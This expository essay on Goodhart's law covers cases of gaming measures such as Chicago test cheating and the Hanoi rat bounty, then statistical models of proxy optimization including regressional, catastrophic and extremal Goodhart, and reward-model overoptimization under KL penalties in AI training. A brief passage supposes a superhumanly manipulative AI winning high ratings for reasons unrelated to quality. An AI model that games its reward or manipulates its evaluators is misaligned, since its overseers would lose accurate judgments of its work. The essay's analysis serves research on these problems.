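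The best measurement of outright cheating comes from Chicago. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt examined years of answer sheets from the city's elementary schools for two signs that a teacher had altered them. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils should keep most of what they have really learned. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same run of correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easy ones. Either sign can occur innocently, but the two should rarely occur together. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and that the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in the stakes.

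In 2002 the school district let the researchers check their method by retesting more than a hundred classes under supervision. Scores in the classes they suspected of cheating fell by more than a full grade level, while classes with large gains but ordinary-looking answers kept those gains. Looking only for large jumps in scores would have cast suspicion on the best teachers in the city as well as those who cheated.

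In a separate study, Jacob found effects beyond altered answer sheets. Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, when Chicago began to attach penalties to them, but younger pupils did no better on a state test that carried no penalties. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies and put more children into special education.

*Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), by the historian Michael Vann, describes a rat bounty in Hanoi in 1902. Rats had thrived in the sewers the French built under their quarter of the city, and officials feared plague. They hired hunters, who killed more than 20,000 rats in a day at the height of the campaign, and then offered the public one cent per tail. Soon live rats without tails began to appear. People were apparently cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, presumably so that they could breed. Health inspectors later found people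 farming rats on the edge of the city, and the administration ended the bounty. The evidence comes from colonial records and is far better than for most stories of this kind, but there is no estimate of how many tails came from farmed rats.

In a more famous version, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped. The German economist Horst Siebert's book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001) did much to popularize the story. The authorities in British India did pay for dead snakes, so it could be true. But the people who retell it give no date, official's name or document for the breeding in Delhi, so it is best treated as a legend until somebody finds documentary evidence.

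### Four responses

People in these cases were doing four different things, which "gaming" tends to run together.

| Response | Examples | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving effort towards what counts | Postponed eye appointments, less science teaching | No |
| Choosing easier cases | Creaming at the employment office | No |
| Altering records | Waiting lists, answer sheets, *pripiski* | Yes |
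| Causing more of what is paid for | Rat farming, false confessions to burglary | Usually |

In the early 1990s, English health authorities had to buy as much approved activity as they could for each pound. Some bought more of whichever operation most improved their ratio of activity to spending. John Appleby, a health economist quoted in *Take aim at NHS targets*, calls this gaming and likewise distinguishes it from "straight lying".

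Gaming in Appleby's sense requires somebody to look at the formula and work out how to do well by it, but effort can also drift towards a measure when nobody does this. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) discusses a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which this happens. Research groups differ in how careful they are, and less careful groups can publish more. Universities hire by number of publications, so the less careful groups place more of their students, who carry on working as they were taught. Over time careless methods take over, although the model does not assume "that anyone actively alters their methods in response to incentives".

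Choosing easier cases can happen in the same way. If a ministry closes the employment offices with the fewest placements, the ones left will include many that happened to have easy clients. Campbell also points out that a programme that admits only the children with the lowest scores on a first test will usually appear to help them, because some of them were having a bad day and will do better next time whatever anyone teaches them. Staff might choose children this way to inflate the programme's results, or because those children seem to need help most.

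Altering a record is different, because the person doing it knows the new entry is wrong. Most of what happened in Hanoi was also deliberate, including the rat farming, although a hunter who spared pregnant females out of habit would also have kept up the supply of rats.

### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the standard theory of misdirected effort in 1991, partly with the debate about paying teachers by test scores in mind. A worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer values both but can measure only the first, as t₁ plus some random noise, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit measured. The worker weighs this pay against C(t₁, t₂), the personal cost of the effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it, up to the point where more would be a burden. The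 rate that suits the employer best is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on each task, σ² is the variance of the noise, and ρ measures the worker's dislike of risk. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome, as it does when both take time from the same working day.

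The denominator reflects an older idea in economics, that employers should attach weaker rewards to noisier measures. The numerator is the new part, and it shrinks when the two tasks compete. If the tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ and B₂ both 1, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the numerator is 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best α is zero or even negative. Holmström and Milgrom also show that when both tasks are essential and the worker minds only the total amount of work, a flat salary can be best even if the measure of the first task is perfect.

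A small example shows the size of the loss. A teacher divides ten hours between r hours of reasoning and d hours of drill. Her pupils' learning is V = √r + √d, so each kind of teaching helps, but with diminishing returns. The test measures only the drill, so the proxy is U = d.

With an even split, learning is √5 + √5 = 4.47 and the test score is 5. If the authority pays her by the score and she cares about nothing else, she spends all ten hours on drill. The score doubles to 10, and learning falls to √10 = 3.16.

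The test was initially a reasonable measure of learning. If every teacher splits her time evenly and they differ only in how many hours they teach, then V = 2√U exactly, and the test ranks them perfectly. Campbell similarly said that real achievement tests may well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". An official who relied on the old relationship would expect a score of 10 to mean learning of 6.32, twice what the pupils actually got. The data behind that relationship were sound, but they came from teachers who had no reason to neglect reasoning.

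A teacher who also cares about learning for its own sake does less harm. Suppose she maximises V + bU, where b is the value of the bonus for each point. At b = 1/3 she chooses nine hours of drill and one of reasoning, and learning falls only to 4. No finite bonus would make her give up reasoning, because the first few minutes of it add so much to learning. Braganza's simulations combine a multitask model with the kind of selection that Smaldino and McElreath describe. In these too, people's own attachment to the goal stops competition from making them pursue only the proxy.

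The model explains why effort shifts toward what is measured, but it leaves out the other three responses, such as a teacher tampering with answer sheets. It applies to anything, human or not, that divides a limited resource between a measured use and an unmeasured one to get a higher score, and AI researchers have built a similar model on that basis.

### When targets helped

A target that distorts effort can still do good if there was little effort before. Suppose the teacher had been spending only four of her ten hours teaching, divided evenly, which gives learning of 2.83. A bonus then leads her to spend all ten hours on drill. This is the worst way to divide ten hours, but her pupils' learning still rises to 3.16.

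Something like this may have happened in the English health service. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, says there is "no doubt" that targets and terror worked there, and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". A fall on its own proves little, given what the auditors found in the waiting lists. But the United Kingdom has four health services, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt the English regime. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study from the national exercise that grades university research, stresses how alike the four were apart from the way governments ran them. (Universities receive money according to these grades, so the case study is itself a response to a target.)

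The economist Carol Propper and colleagues used this difference in a 2010 study that compared England with Scotland before and after the targets. They found that the targets shortened waits. They also looked for the damage that the multitask model would predict, in activity that officials monitored less closely and in patients' health when they left hospital, and did not find it. The English targets therefore did not, on the whole, improve the measure while making the service worse, though a national average could easily hide what happened at the eye hospital in Bristol.

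Experiments that rewarded teachers for their pupils' test results have had mixed results. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe and colleagues studied a programme that gave prizes to teachers in randomly chosen schools when their pupils did well in exams. Teachers were absent as often as before but held more exam preparation sessions. Scores rose on the exams used to award the prizes, but the gains did not last after the programme ended. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly assigned bonuses based on pupils' progress in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses. Chicago's teachers had cut back on those subjects, and the multitask model would predict a loss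 in them if the Indian teachers had already been working as hard as they could.

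## What does selection on a noisy measure do when nobody is gaming it?

Suppose a thousand job applicants sit a test without knowing what it is for, an honest examiner marks it, and the employer hires the top scorer. Even though nobody has reacted to the measure, the top score will almost certainly overstate that applicant's ability. The same is true when a developer has a language model write a thousand answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, provided the reward model's errors behave like the errors in the test.

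### The best of a thousand

Let V be a candidate's ability, X the error in the test and U = V + X the score. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The employer wants to know E[V | U = u], the average ability of candidates who score u.

One way to find it is to look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of the two is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Under these assumptions, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the score carries no information about V − kU, whose average stays at zero. On average, then, V equals kU:

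E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If ability and scores are both measured from their averages, a candidate's expected ability is their score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If ability and error both have a variance of 1, that share is one half, and a candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2.

If an employer tests 1,000 applicants whose ability and test error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the most able applicant has an ability of 3.24 on average. An employer who could see ability directly would hire that person. Test scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 4.58, and the applicant who achieved it has an expected ability of half that, 2.29. If the error variance is 4 instead, the highest score rises to about 7.25 on average,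 but only a fifth of that is expected to be ability, so the top scorer's expected ability falls to about 1.45.

| Candidates | Best score | Ability of the person hired | Ability of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

These averages assume that both variances are 1. As the employer considers more people, the gap between the winner's score and ability grows from 1.09 to 3.44. But the winner's ability also grows, so the employer always does better on average with a larger pool. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of their four effects because no inexact measure can avoid it, but they also note that the goal is higher among the selected cases than it would otherwise have been.

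Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Francis Galton found in the 1880s that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. If the employer tested the winner again, the new error would average zero and the expected score would be 2.29, a fall of half even though nobody cheated. A lower score on a second test therefore does not prove cheating on the first, which is why Jacob and Levitt needed other high-gaining classes for comparison when they retested pupils in Chicago.

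### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, such as a manager comparing forecasts, should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. An option is more likely to come top when its estimate happens to be too high, so choosing the highest estimate introduces an upward bias.

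Their simplest case has three options, each with an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. If all three are really worth zero, the highest estimate still averages 0.85, so the manager's average disappointment is also 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the manager picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave the disappointment at one unit apart as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in a correction that their simulation had contained an error, which a consultant had pointed out to them.

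Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), that the curse lies in the manager's overly optimistic forecast of the result, and that her decision was sensible given what she knew. One of Gelman's readers compared it to the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. Gelman agreed that the mathematical structure is similar.

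Choosing the action with the highest estimate can lead to a bad decision when some estimates are much less reliable than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with five actions that are each worth $10 and five that each lose $20. The estimates for the good actions have a standard deviation of $2, and those for the bad ones $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, and about 90% of the time it is the highest overall.

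Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The manager starts with a prior, a judgement of what such options are usually worth, and moves each estimate towards it, further if the estimate is less reliable. Suppose her prior for actions of this kind has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. By the same formula as for the test, she should keep 400/(400 + 10,000), or about 4%, of an estimate with a standard deviation of $100, and 99% of an estimate with a standard deviation of $2. The apparent $96 shrinks to less than $4, while an estimate of $12 for a good action hardly changes, so she now chooses the better action. For the job candidates, whose errors all have the same variance, the correction halves every score, which removes the bias from the employer's forecast but doesn't change who comes top.

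*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, accordingly rates regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Arbital expresses less confidence, because the remedy works only if the prior and the variances are correct. An analyst who wrongly believes that a wild estimate is precise will not shrink it enough, and a search through a very large number of options tends to find such estimates. An employer can measure a test's reliability by giving it twice, but nobody has a comparable figure for each text that a reward model might have to score, so the remedy is hard to apply in AI training.

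Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. A system that searches for high values of U will tend to find places where U exceeds V, even if it isn't trying to defeat its designers, and a wider search will find larger excesses. He argues that this also happens when a system is trained by small adjustments rather than by choosing from a list of candidates, because the adjustments still follow any upward errors in the score. The table of job candidates is consistent with his claim about the errors, but results can steadily improve even as the errors grow. Garrabrant observed, in a remark recorded in the same entry, that choosing the highest score is still the best strategy when ability and score are jointly normal.

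### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If a measure is only loosely related to a goal, choosing by the measure will, unsurprisingly, not find the best case. In Strathern's version of the law the measure gets worse, and in Goodhart's the regularity collapses. Neither happens with regressional Goodhart, because the score was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone used it and is no worse a guide at the top end.

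By the formula, candidates who score u have an average ability of u/2, whether u is 0.5 or 5. An official who estimated this relationship from ordinary candidates would correctly predict the expected ability of the top scorer in a million. The same kind of extrapolation failed for the teacher who was paid for drill.

The correlation between score and ability does weaken among the top scorers, as the post mentions in passing. It is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand, because their scores lie close together while their abilities still vary a good deal. An employer who has narrowed the field this far will learn little from the remaining differences in score. But the correlation in this group would be just as low if no employer had looked at the scores, so using the measure as a target can't have lowered it.

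The post's preferred definition of Goodhart's law counts only failures beyond the unavoidable loss from an imperfect correlation, so it would exclude the regressional case. The post also discusses a broader definition that would cover every failure that comes from optimizing an imperfect proxy.

Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant and his later work either admit or address many of these points. He wrote that the paper had drawn a clearer connection to the fact that the highest scorers on one trait are seldom the highest on another, even when the two are closely correlated. He also cited his later posts on how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ. His reply explains where to find the distinctions but does not claim that the measure gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization "causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between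 goal and proxy. Taken literally, that definition excludes the normal case.

The objection seems right about the name, and it also affects what anyone can claim about AI. In the normal case, a developer relying only on regressional Goodhart should expect the chosen outputs to be worse than their scores suggest, but she has no reason yet to expect more optimization to make them worse than they were before.

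### When errors have heavy tails

That reassurance depends on the bell curve. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. In 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas published a partial answer, which depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose half of the candidates are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The employer accepts everyone whose score is at least t. A good candidate passes if the error is at least t − 1, and a bad one if it is at least t + 1. The quality of those who pass therefore depends on how much less often the error reaches t + 1 than t − 1. The table gives the average V among them for three kinds of error, all positive and independent of V.

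| Threshold t | Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ | Pr(X > x) = e^(−x) | Pr(X > x) = e^(−x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |

The errors in the last column are light-tailed. To pass, a bad candidate needs two more units of luck than a good one, which is already thousands of times rarer at t = 2 and becomes rarer still as t rises, so almost everyone who passes is good. With the exponential errors in the middle column, the extra luck is always 7.4 times rarer, so raising the threshold doesn't change the mix. The errors in the first column are heavy-tailed. An error above 99 is only about 6% more common than one above 101, so at a threshold of 100 good and bad candidates pass at nearly the same rate.

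With the heavy-tailed errors, the employer gets an average of 0.93 by accepting a little over half of the candidates, but only 0.03 by accepting the top one in a million. A random choice would give zero. Hard selection therefore loses almost all of the gain from mild selection, even though nobody has gamed the test and its errors are independent of ability.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the general result for heavy tails. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that

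- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that Pr(X₁ + X₂ > t)/Pr(X > t) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂;
- the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that tᵖ · Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so in the limit selecting by the proxy is no better than not selecting at all. The second condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It means that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one enormous error, and since either error could be the enormous one, the ratio is 2.

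For the proof, they write the average as

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) Pr(X > t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) Pr(X > t − v) dv

where f is the density of V. Each value v receives a weight equal to the chance that the error makes up the rest of the distance to t. When t is very large, the tail of X is so flat that all moderate values of v get nearly the same weight, and V keeps the distribution it started with. The proof then has to show that the other cases hardly matter. Very negative values of V are rare to begin with. V and X can both be large, but with heavy tails this is much less likely than a single huge error. V can also come close to t on its own, but its tail is too thin for this to happen often enough.

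The companion theorem covers errors with very light tails, for which Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) approaches zero. If V is independent of X, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. For any level c, a case with V below c needs at least one more unit of error to pass than a case with V above c + 1. As t rises, that extra unit becomes arbitrarily unlikely, so the share of passing cases with V below c falls to zero. Since c could be any number, the average goal among passing cases eventually exceeds any given level. Normal errors meet this condition, and exponential ones fall between the two theorems.

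The tail of the goal also matters. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, their roles in the first theorem are reversed, and an extremely high score is almost entirely due to V. A venture capitalist whose best companies are thousands of times more valuable than the typical one can tolerate quite large errors in judging them.

### Penalties for straying from the starting model

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the probability that the new model produces output x and Q(x) is the old model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Developers hope that a model close to its starting point will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores reliably.

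Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope also fails if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. There is then a policy with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as you like. Take rewards with the tail 1/x³ from the example above. The starting model produces an output with a reward above one million about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new policy could produce such outputs once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by more than 1,000, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.03. If the high rewards are due to error and the goal is light-tailed, the average value of the goal hardly changes.

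With light-tailed rewards, limiting divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded goal, the goal will increase without limit as developers gradually relax the penalty on divergence.

These theorems establish which policies exist, but not whether training would find one of the bad ones. A training run that learns from its own outputs is unlikely to find an output that the starting model writes once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the details of training. They consider it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case performance on the goal could still improve. They also examined two real reward models, whose rewards looked light-tailed.

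Developers could rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the trader no incentive to pursue its largest gains or avoid its largest losses.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Both threshold theorems assume that error and goal are independent. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, finds this implausible. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances, and they worry that in other circumstances the two will be unrelated or even opposed. Such error does not resemble random noise that is the same everywhere. A smiling face usually means that somebody is happy, but it would not in a world with more artificial faces than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal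 is usually informative, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation could get a high rating for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice", but say they wanted to study regressional Goodhart by itself because others had already formalised the more obvious conflicts between a proxy and a goal. That is a fair reason for proving the theorem, and the heavy-tailed half is more striking because the assumptions are so favourable. The light-tailed half is more vulnerable, because a developer can rely on its conclusion that optimization will go well only if she knows that the errors are independent.

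A weaker assumption, such as that the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, is not enough, as an example from the same paper shows. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This is like a judge who recognises excellent and terrible essays perfectly but marks mediocre ones erratically. Mediocre essays can get extreme marks by luck, which excellent essays get only if they deserve them, and far more of the highest marks go to mediocre essays.

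The paper gives the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] in this example as 0, but the correct limit is 1. When the threshold is high, almost all cases above it do have V in the band between −1 and 1, because the chance that V reaches t unaided, roughly e^(−t²/2), is tiny compared with the chance of a large enough error, roughly e^(−(t − v)²/8). But the chance of a large enough error depends on v. Expanding the square gives a factor of e^(tv/4), which gives more weight to the largest values of v in the band as t rises. The average is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100, and it approaches 1. A limit of 0 would require a heavy-tailed error inside the band, so that all the values in it kept nearly equal weight.

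The mistake does not affect the lesson that Kwa and colleagues draw. With independent errors of the same variance, V would average about t/5 and grow without limit, but in this example it never exceeds 1. Oddly, the only difference is that the judge here is more accurate about the best and worst essays. Good results under independence depend partly on the judge overrating excellent cases as often as mediocre ones, which nobody would consider desirable in a judge.

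Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop independence, and they sort the possible outcomes of ever-stronger selection into four classes.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
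| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

The labels differ from those in earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe that work as using "weak" when the proxy and goal stopped being correlated, and "strong" when the goal decreased as selection became stricter. The job candidates with normal errors are a weak case in the earlier scheme and a benign one in the later. The good and bad candidates with heavy-tailed errors are a strong case in the earlier scheme because their average falls from 0.93. They are a weak case in the later scheme because it falls only to zero, halfway between the best and worst values. The meaning of "strong Goodhart" therefore depends on which definition a writer is using.

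Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary agrees with the theorems of Kwa and Thomas for independent errors. A light-tailed goal gives the benign outcome when the errors are light-tailed and the weak outcome when they are heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed goal with light-tailed errors shows no Goodhart effect. When both the goal and the errors are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

Their first new result keeps the normal distributions but lets goal and error have a covariance c. For high thresholds,

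E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the same fraction as before. The goal still grows without limit, so they conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the tails are light. But they assume that the goal varies more than the error, and the conclusion needs this or a similar condition. Even with bell curves, selection can lower the goal if the error is large and negatively correlated with the goal. For example, if Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, so a higher score means a lower goal on average.

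Their second result illustrates the strong outcome. The goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is zero. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. For one choice of parameters, the average goal when the proxy exceeds a threshold t is about 1/t², or 0.01 at t = 10. If the error's tail is somewhat lighter, the average is about 1/t³, so it approaches zero faster. Lighter tails are safer when errors are independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi made the error depend on the goal so that, with a lighter tail, an error of a given size requires an even smaller goal. They do not argue that real proxies have errors of this form, but their example shows that the tail alone is not enough to judge the danger.

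### How bad is the baseline?

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where heavy optimization leaves the goal no better achieved than at the start. A reader of the original posts objected to "catastrophic" because a catastrophe should be much worse than average, while in the theorem the optimization merely achieves nothing. An AI company could even find the result encouraging, since it seems to imply that optimizing a bad proxy is at worst harmless.

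The reply was that "catastrophic" echoed a standard term in machine learning. In catastrophic forgetting, a network trained on a second task loses its ability at the first. It does no worse at the first task than an untrained network, but everything it had learned is gone. Another point in the reply was that the baseline may not be harmless. Developers use human feedback because a model that has only learned to imitate text doesn't satisfy them. If the feedback achieved nothing, they would have the model they were trying to improve. For a very capable system, the equivalent of an average outcome might be competently carrying out a plan chosen at random, which could be disastrous.

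The theorem measures success against the average of the pool, so it cannot settle whether that average is tolerable. The same equations apply to a café that hires a random applicant and a hospital that lets one operate, but the café has wasted the cost of its test, while the hospital has put patients at risk.

If the error is independent of the goal V, selection never makes the average of V worse than the baseline. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the original posts, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, passing the threshold t requires V to be at least t − x, and the average of V above a cutoff cannot be lower than its overall average. This holds for every x, so it also holds when averaged over all x. Optimizing a proxy can therefore leave people worse off on average than no optimization only if the errors depend on the goal or some mechanism other than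 selection is involved.

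## Why can pushing a measure to its extreme lower the thing it stands for?

Even with accurate measurements, a basketball scout who kept raising the height he required would eventually have been left with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk. In such cases, called extremal Goodhart, the proxy's error depends on the goal, unlike in most theorems about noise, so the goal can fall while the proxy rises.

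### Two ways for a relationship to give out

One of the two forms Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish is model insufficiency, in which a single relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that is accurate only for ordinary cases. This happens in machine learning when somebody fits a low-degree polynomial to a curve because the higher-order terms are small in the available data.

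Suppose a mineral in the soil adds x − x³/300 to a field's yield, where x is the amount of the mineral. A land buyer who has seen only fields with x up to 2 will conclude that yield rises one for one with the mineral, and at x = 2 she will overestimate the added yield by about 1%. If she then looks for fields with more of the mineral, the extra yield will increase until x = 10, where it peaks at 6.7. At x = 20, the mineral reduces the yield by 6.7. Very precise measurements of ordinary fields could have revealed the cubic term.

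In a change of regime, by contrast, the relationship changes at some threshold, so that V = U + x when the proxy is below it and V = U + y when the proxy is above it, with different errors x and y. Even precise measurements below the threshold would not reveal the relationship above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the range it was designed for. The relation between altitude and wind speed also changes above the layer of air that the ground slows down.

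In both forms the regulator only selects among existing cases, and nobody reacts to her. Neither form implies that the goal must fall. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low beyond its limit, the damage there will be greater than she would expect from the reading.

### A limit on what is possible

Garrabrant gives a geometric example in which pushing the proxy far enough lowers the goal. Let the proxy U and the goal V each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The average goal at a given proxy value is then 0.8U, which keeps rising as U rises. Suppose, however, that only points within a distance of 5 from the origin are possible, so U² + V² ≤ 25. This excludes about one point in 5,000. Somebody with a thousand observations would still find a correlation of about 0.8 and have little reason to suspect a limit.

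| Proxy U | Average goal without the limit | Highest possible goal | Average goal with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At U = 3 the limit hardly matters. At U = 4.9 the goal cannot exceed √(25 − 4.9²), or about 1, however strongly the proxy and the goal are correlated among ordinary points. At U = 5, the proxy's maximum, the goal is 0, which is the average of the whole population.

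Random search would rarely get that far. The highest-scoring of a million random points has a proxy value of about 4.2, only a little past the peak, and a goal of about 2.4. A method that moves step by step towards higher proxy values, as training does, could reach 5.

The result depends entirely on the shape of the limit. Suppose instead that both quantities must stay between -5 and 5, but every combination within those bounds is possible. The thousand observations fit this world just as well, yet the average value of the goal at U = 5 is about 3.9. The two worlds differ only in whether points exist with both values close to 5. An imperfect proxy is therefore not enough to imply extremal Goodhart, which also depends on which combinations of values the world contains.

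### Features that the proxy omits

Limited resources are one reason to expect something like the circle. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features, s₁ to s_L. People want more of each feature, so the goal V(s) rises with all of them, but so does a cost C(s). A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no feature sᵢ is below its minimum, bᵢ. The proxy U includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. A robot, standing for any AI system, moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

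If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If the robot stopped at a state where some omitted feature k was still above its minimum, it could lower k slightly without changing the proxy, which ignores k. That would free resources for a small increase in a feature that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the state where the robot stopped wasn't the maximum.

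Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a platform that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than the other two, so the designer uses their sum as the proxy.

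Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy, revenue plus engagement, is then only 10, and it can rise to 14.1. At that point, diversity and well-being are at zero and the total is also 14.1, lower than at the start. Near this extreme, small gains in the proxy require much larger losses elsewhere. When the measured features are at 7 and the others at 1, raising each measured feature by 0.01 lowers each of the others by about 0.07.

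Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that sending the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", and they prove a further theorem about when it is harmful. The theorem's condition, which I will call Compactness, is that for every level, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and a goal value of at least that level is compact.

Roughly, the condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or puts the goal below the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits some features of the goal will push the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

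Diminishing returns and rising costs make Compactness likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in the ratio (∂V/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is how much the goal V gains per unit of cost C as feature i increases. Suppose that V and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and that each feature's marginal cost stays above some positive number. Then Compactness holds if each feature's ratio never rises, and tends to zero, as that feature grows.

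### When does the goal end up lower than it started?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth examines the same model and argues that Compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal is V = x + y and the proxy is U = x.

The best feasible state has x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and a goal of 6.64. Optimizing the proxy leads to y = 0 and x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25, so the goal is also 4.25. If the world starts at (3, 3), the goal falls from 6 to 4.25, though it may first rise to almost 6.6 if the robot uses up the spare resources before cutting y. If the world starts at (2, 2), the goal ends up higher, at 4.25 instead of 4.

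Compactness holds in this example wherever the world starts, so it is too weak to explain why optimization does harm from one starting point and good from the other. The theorem guarantees a bad result only if y can go low enough. If y's minimum were −10, the goal would end at about −5.7, but here, as Neth puts it, "The lower bound rescues us," because y cannot fall below zero.

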